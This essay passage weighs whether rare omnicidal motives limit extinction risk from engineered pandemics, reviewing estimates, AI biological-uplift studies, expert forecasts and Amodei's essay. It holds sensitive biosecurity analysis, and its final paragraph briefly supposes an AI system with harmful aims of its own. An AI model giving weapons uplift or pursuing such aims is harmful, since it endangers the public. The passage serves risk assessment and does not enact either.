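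Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of 1.4 in a million a year, which extends a power law and allows for indirect extinctions, is some 300 million times higher than Grilo's. Grilo argues against such power laws in *Can a war cause human extinction* on the grounds that deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the curve must eventually fall faster than a power law does. That is true at the limit, but it doesn't show that the curve falls steeply well before the limit, as his tiny estimate assumes.

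The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest terrorist event. Even so, *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) puts the chance of at least one attack of that size since 1968 at 11–35%, so a good model could have allowed for it. An attack that killed everyone would kill more than two million times as many people as September 11. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh writes of "deep uncertainty" because extinction would take events that have been extremely improbable or have never happened.

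Grilo presents his numbers as priors, or starting points to adjust for evidence about particular weapons. He adds that weapons also improved greatly between 1400 and 2000 without producing anything close to extinction, so a much higher estimate needs extraordinary evidence. In a comment on Kaufman's post, he also suggested that defences might keep up. These points are reasonable, and his estimate is good evidence that terrorists like those of the past, with weapons like those of the past, won't kill everyone. But Kaufman predicts different attackers with different weapons, and an estimate as low as one in 230 trillion requires near certainty that Kaufman's prediction is wrong.

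### How many capable people it would take

The rarity of omnicidal motives protects us only while the capability to act on them is also rare. To use invented numbers, if one person in 100 million is omnicidal, there are 80 such people among 8 billion. If one in 10,000 such people has the skills and resources for a serious attempt, the expected number of capable omnicidal actors is 0.008, so there are probably none. If one in 10 has them, the expected number is 8.

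Some of the eight capable actors will never act, and most attempts to cause extinction may fail. If, again for illustration, one in 10 of them makes an attempt and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the expected number of successes is 8 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0008, a chance of about 1 in 1,250. With 0.008 capable actors instead of eight, the chance is below one in a million. With eight capable actors and one in 10 of them trying, about one attempt in 24 would have to succeed to reach Ord's estimate of 1 in 30.

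The one-in-10 assumption is also demanding. If omnicidal people are no more skilled than anyone else, it implies that 800 million people could make a serious attempt at killing everybody. There would have to be 100 million capable people in the world for us to expect even one of them to be omnicidal. The 80 omnicidal people would also be thinly scattered, about one for every 100 million people, so they would struggle to form the groups that Kallenborn and Ackerman think they need.

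The result changes greatly if the motive is less rare. If one person in a million were omnicidal, there would be 8,000 such people, and we would expect to find one among a million capable people. Nobody has measured the rate. rosehadshar (2022), in *How big are risks from non-state actors?*, found roughly one terrorist attack a year for every 700,000 people worldwide, and argued that attacks with omnicidal intent must be far rarer, since most attacks kill nobody and most terrorists have political goals that require survivors. Among active American environmentalists, the rate for attacks of any kind was only about 0.01 per million. But these figures count attacks, so they would leave out anyone who is waiting for the means to kill everyone.

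The risk also depends on whether the people with the motive have the skill. Kaufman expects some omnicidal people to be capable, careful and able to work in secret for years. Kallenborn and Ackerman's examples of depression, trauma and delusion suggest people who would find such a project unusually hard. Both kinds probably exist, but almost all the danger comes from the kind Kaufman describes, and their number is the least certain part of the calculation. The figure of 80 also counts only the people in the group at one time, and new people would keep joining over a century.

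### Catastrophe without a wish for extinction

The worry that a mass-casualty attack might kill more people than intended has some basis in history, because biological attacks vary widely in their effects. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that Japan's attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, but one led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. That is about 90 times the average, though still far short of billions.

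An attack could also do its worst damage through the response to it. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a limited attack with an engineered pathogen that leads governments to restrict biological research so severely that scientists can't deal with a later and much worse pandemic. The attackers wouldn't need to want to kill everyone, and they would need only fairly modest means. But the scenario depends on an unlucky sequence of events, so Kallenborn and Ackerman don't consider it likely.

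States have far greater resources than any terrorist group. FJehn describes a model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson in which a biological attacker must complete a series of difficult steps, and better-resourced actors are more likely to complete each one. Small advantages at each step multiply into a large overall advantage. To use invented numbers, if there are five steps, an actor with a 50% chance at each succeeds about 3% of the time, while one with a 5% chance at each succeeds about three times in ten million. There would have to be 100,000 times as many of the weaker actors to pose the same risk. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that powerful actors currently account for most of the danger, although this could change if the steps become much easier. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes a similar warning from Nelson and Rebecca Hersman that the focus on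 lone attackers leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

A state has no obvious reason to want its own population dead, but it might build a weapon that could kill everyone and hope never to use it. Ord mentions deterrence as a motive, as well as extortion, which a terrorist organisation might also attempt. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think the incentive to build such a deterrent could arise in an unstable political environment or after a breakdown of the Biological Weapons Convention. The danger would then come from an accident, a miscalculation or a threat that somebody felt bound to carry out.

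Thorstad argues only that a single sentence can't support Ord's suggestion, not that the suggestion is false. His answer that nuclear weapons are already "a much more targeted deterrent" is persuasive for states that have them. A threat to destroy an enemy's cities is more believable than a threat to release a disease that would also kill the people making the threat. A deterrent also works only if the enemy knows about it, so a state that relied on biological weapons would have to admit to violating a treaty.

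The answer is weaker for actors without nuclear weapons. Only nine states have them, and a terrorist group that wanted to extort a government wouldn't. A state with nuclear weapons may also still want biological ones. The Soviet Union kept its biological programme until 1992, more than four decades after its first nuclear test. That programme wasn't meant to threaten all of humanity, so it is only indirect evidence about doomsday weapons. NTI (2024), introducing a collection of essays on how to discourage states from developing bioweapons, calls the discussion "underdeveloped" compared with the broad and deep literature on nuclear deterrence.

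Millett and Snyder-Beattie roughly estimate the extinction risk from biological warfare without assuming that anybody wants extinction. Using a power law to extrapolate from 97 wars between 1820 and 1997, they estimate that one war in 10,000 would kill more than five billion people. They assume that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons would be responsible for the deaths in a tenth of wars on that scale, and that a tenth of those wars would eventually lead to extinction. This gives a risk of 5 in 10 million a year, or about 1 in 20,000 per century. The two tenths are guesses, and the power law is open to Grilo's objection. Even so, the estimate is more than 600 times lower than Ord's 1 in 30, so anyone defending Ord's figure by appeal to war between states would need to argue that future weapons will be far more dangerous than this record implies.

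## Whether AI gives the few who want extinction the means

The motivational objection depends on few actors having both the motive and the capability to cause extinction. An AI model that gave expert help to anyone who asked could give the capability to people who already have the motive, even if their number stayed the same.

AI could also make a deadly epidemic more likely without making human extinction much more likely. Nearly all the research on AI and biological weapons concerns epidemics that kill thousands or millions of people, so it bears less directly on Thorstad's argument about extinction than it first appears to.

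### Amodei's loner and virologist

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) dates to 26 January 2026. He starts from Bill Joy's warning 25 years earlier that new technologies could give individuals the power to destroy on a large scale.

Amodei suspects that, until now, ability and motive may have been negatively correlated. Somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. He names exceptions, such as Ted Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax letters, but thinks they drew so much attention because they were unusual. He fears that an AI model could guide an ordinary person through weeks or months of difficult work, much as technical support helps somebody fix a computer. This would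 give the ability of a virologist to a "disturbed loner" who lacks a virologist's reasons for restraint.

Many terrorists are well educated, which might seem to count against Amodei's suspicion that able people are less likely than others to want to attack. He answers that if an attack takes great ability, the people who succeed will be able ones even if his suspicion is right. This is a good answer, but it also means that the education of past attackers can't show whether the suspicion is right about the wider population.

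He thinks the best objection is that violent people may not want to use biology, because an attack could infect them, is hard to aim, doesn't suit military-style fantasies and takes months of patience. Styles of mass murder also come and go like fads. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings later became more common, without any change in technology to explain it. But he calls this "very flimsy protection", because fads change, the September 11 hijackers were patient, and a wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". Even so, he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible.

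Most of the attackers Amodei describes want to kill many people, but not everyone. He writes of deaths in the millions, and one future motive he fears is the wish to target people of a particular ancestry. If he is right, AI makes terrible attacks more likely, and some of the added extinction risk would come from attackers who killed more people than they meant to.

### Biology in 2085

Steven Byrnes had made a more general point two years earlier, in a comment on Thorstad's Part 13. Thorstad cites experts who find little empirical support for alarm about do-it-yourself biology. Byrnes replied that Ord's estimate runs to the end of the century, and that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023. Even if we were certain of this, he argued, we would have no empirical support for it yet. He raised the same objection to the evidence from the Soviet weapons programme, which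 worked with the science of its time.

Vasco Grilo answered that present evidence can still help. For example, one could compare the number of laboratory accidents with the falling cost of reading DNA and extend the trend. He also pointed out that Thorstad accepts that biology will change, but asks for an argument that it will change enough to justify a figure as high as Ord's.

Byrnes is right that a lack of evidence today is a poor reason for confidence about 2085. His reply answers one criticism of Ord, but it doesn't support any particular number, so it doesn't make Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 more plausible. AI has made part of this dispute easier to test, because researchers can now measure whether untrained people do expert work better with a model's help.

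### What the models do for novices

The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure the practical judgement that scientists normally acquire in the lab. Its questions are about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. In 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The virologists had internet access and answered questions within their own specialities. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the company's Claude models went from below expert level to comfortably above it within a year.

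A test score measures what a model knows, but the relevant measure here is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other sources such as the internet. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. A similar experiment, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, found no significant difference, but it used models from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest.

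Planning a biological attack is easier than doing the laboratory work. In a 2024 Anthropic pilot study, eight participants attempted basic laboratory tasks. Those who could use Claude did not do detectably better than those with only the internet, who did surprisingly well.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe a much larger trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core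 tasks.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Amodei wrote that models might by then have been "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas. The trial's range includes a doubling but not a tripling, although he was not describing the same tasks.

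Still, the result was far from what specialists and superforecasters had expected. They had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. The AI group had access to o3, which had beaten nearly all the virologists on SecureBio's test, so a very high score on that test doesn't guarantee that a model will help a beginner much.

Later work suggests that the trial understates what newer models can do. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, while models from 2026 were more accurate. Some of the failures therefore came from errors that developers have since reduced, rather than from the participants' lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how gained through practice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge”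 Barrier*, argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. However, better advice may raise completion rates less than it raises accuracy. Participants in both groups of the 2025 trial found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

Anthropic's assessments have become more worrying. In a review of the company's risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from the second half of 2026, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. That is roughly the uplift Amodei feared, at least for models without safeguards. However, this is the company's judgement about capability rather than a count of novices who succeeded.

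### Estimates of how many people would attack

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's test. Most participants expected AI to match that team after 2030, but o3 had already done so by April 2025.

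The experts' 1.5% forecast is not a reliable guide to what they think now, because they made it before the laboratory trial showed how little a model with that score helped novices. The median expert also gave a slightly lower figure, 1.25%, for a world in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, which sounds much more dangerous than a high test score. The answers probably reflect a general sense that capable AI makes the risk several times higher. The experts thought safeguards could undo most of the increase, bringing the 1.25% down to 0.4% if AI companies prevented misuse and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

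Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates motive and ability separately, so the model is more useful for judging Thorstad's objection. It covers individuals and groups of up to five people who try to cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. In its main AI scenario, AI systems enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus in a laboratory and also help with the rest of the plan. The attempt rates below apply to people who could carry out the whole project.

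| Group | People | Could do the laboratory work, now / with AI | Attempts per million able people a year, now / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 150,000 | 20% / 40% | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% / 11% | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% / 1% | 0.01 / 0.02 |

After allowing for practical obstacles outside the laboratory, Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could do it now and 981,000 could with AI. In the model, about one attack in five would start an epidemic. With AI, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave similar or somewhat lower figures, but they had read Righetti's reasoning first, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

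When the model's central values are multiplied, trained biologists account for about three quarters of the attempts now but only about a fifth with AI, because so many other people gain the ability. Amodei predicts the same change but makes a different assumption about motive. Righetti thinks biologists with the ability are ten times more likely to make an attempt than graduates in other subjects who have it, partly because biologists know the option exists and have a better chance of success. Amodei thinks biologists are less likely to want to kill. Both could be right, because a person can want to kill without being willing to spend months on a virus. If biologists are also less likely to make an attempt, the people who gain the ability through AI are more dangerous than the model assumes.

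Righetti also doubles the attempt rate for everyone except the biologists, reasoning that more people will try something when it is more likely to work. So AI could increase the number of people who have the means and also the number who act on the motive, and an argument that treats the motive as fixed would leave out the second effect.

The attempt rates are the weakest part of the model. One of Righetti's methods, counting people with relevant extreme beliefs, gives a lower bound as small as 0.00002 attempts per million people a year. Survey answers go as high as 100 per million, which Righetti thinks is too high. The model's values fall between these extremes and draw on past attempts to obtain unconventional weapons and on rarer kinds of violence, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents. They are informed guesses about people who want an epidemic, most of whom probably don't want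 extinction, and the model has no separate estimate for those who do.

### Why so few trained people attack

Sceptics can cite Transformer's observation that biological attacks remain extremely rare even though the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, said that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and "they're busy". Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use a biological weapon.

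Almost all the experts Righetti consulted agreed that exceptionally few people want to cause an epidemic, although several thought one attempt in a generation was plausible. Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists toward weapons that don't spread from person to person, and the COVID-19 pandemic doesn't seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to them.

Practitioners also mention obstacles other than knowledge. Righetti's interviewees described several imperfect layers of defence, including the difficulty of obtaining materials, working for months without detection and avoiding the ordinary mistakes that lone attackers are prone to make. Aum Shinrikyo made sarin but released it badly. Peeter Laas, the gene technologist who supported Thorstad in the forum thread, doubted that a lone attacker could cause more than a regional incident. Jeff Kaufman replied that a contagious disease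 can spread widely from a small start. Batalis pointed out that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, so it is hard to tell whether knowledge or something else is the barrier.

The record of past attempts is weaker evidence that people lack the motive than it looks. Righetti estimates that about 22,000 biologists could both make a virus and overcome the practical obstacles. If that many had been able to for the past 25 years, at a rate of 0.3 attempts per million people a year, we would expect about 0.17 attempts over the whole period, with an 85% chance of none. Even at ten times that rate, the chance of none would be 19%. Some attempts also never become public. Official figures imply about one incident involving the poison ricin every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use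 it.

Amodei can add that the record mostly concerns trained people, the group he thinks least likely to attack. The sceptics' better point is that AI helps with only some of the obstacles. Even perfect advice would not make an impatient person patient, for example. The remaining obstacles may well keep the number of attacks far below the number of people who could carry one out, but it is hard to say how far.

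### From an epidemic to extinction

AI that raised everyone to the level of a virologist would not give anyone the means to kill all of humanity, because virologists don't have the means themselves. Transformer reports that experts doubt whether even the most brilliant virologists could create the most extreme kind of pathogen today. The risk of extinction depends much more on whether AI lets the most capable people do things nobody can do now than on whether it spreads existing skills. Righetti separates these two questions, and the model deals mainly with existing skills.

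There is less evidence about new capabilities, and it isn't reassuring. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for helping to create *novel* weapons. It said this was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Most of the experts Transformer interviewed were likewise more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases the company disclosed in September 2026 of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Such research doesn't show that a scientist wanted a weapon, let alone one that would kill everybody.

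Thorstad's motivational objection still largely holds if AI mostly helps groups with skills and money, because he thinks those groups are the least likely to want to kill all of humanity. The objection would be much weaker if a later model gave the same new abilities to everyone.

Amodei mentions one possible route to extinction, which is "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. He writes that in the worst case they could destroy all life on Earth. Scientists warned in 2024 that mirror bacteria might become possible within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than those of early 2026 might shorten that time and help somebody create them. But he stresses that it is very uncertain whether such organisms could be created and what effects they would have, and he gives no probability for this route.

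The forecasts of epidemics don't show whether AI could give someone the means to cause extinction. Righetti bases the severity of an attack mainly on natural epidemics and uses an average of 2.5 million deaths, with a range up to 10 million, or about one person in 800. In another scenario, where AI also helps to discover dangerous viruses, the range extends to 100 million, or about one person in 80. Past epidemics are an imperfect guide to a designed one, but forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, especially the experts, thought that human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the record of natural ones would imply.

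If Righetti's rate with AI, 1.05% a year, lasted for a century, lone attackers would cause about one epidemic. About one in 30 such epidemics would have to end in existential catastrophe to account for all of Ord's estimate. At the present rate, more than one in five would have to. AI therefore makes Ord's estimate easier to reach, but the estimate still depends mostly on an assumption about what happens after the first 10,000 deaths. The tournament's forecasters disagreed most about a similar step, from a very large death toll to extinction.

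Another rough comparison multiplies Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for bioterrorism, about 1 in 7,000 per century, by seven, the increase in Righetti's model. The result is about 1 in 1,000, still more than 30 times lower than Ord's figure. A sevenfold increase may be too large, because most of the additional attackers would be less skilled people using known viruses, and their attacks would probably be less likely than an expert's to cause extinction. If AI also made entirely new weapons possible, the increase could be much larger, but none of these studies estimates it.

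All of this concerns people who misuse AI. Amodei assumes at the start of his argument that AI systems do what humans want, and the motivational objection also covers only human aims. The objection gives no reason to think that an AI system with harmful aims of its own would be unlikely to want everyone dead, or that it would need to recruit people who did. Some high estimates of the risk of extinction by pathogen may include the risk from such systems, and the rarity of people who want to kill everyone is no reason to lower that part of an estimate.
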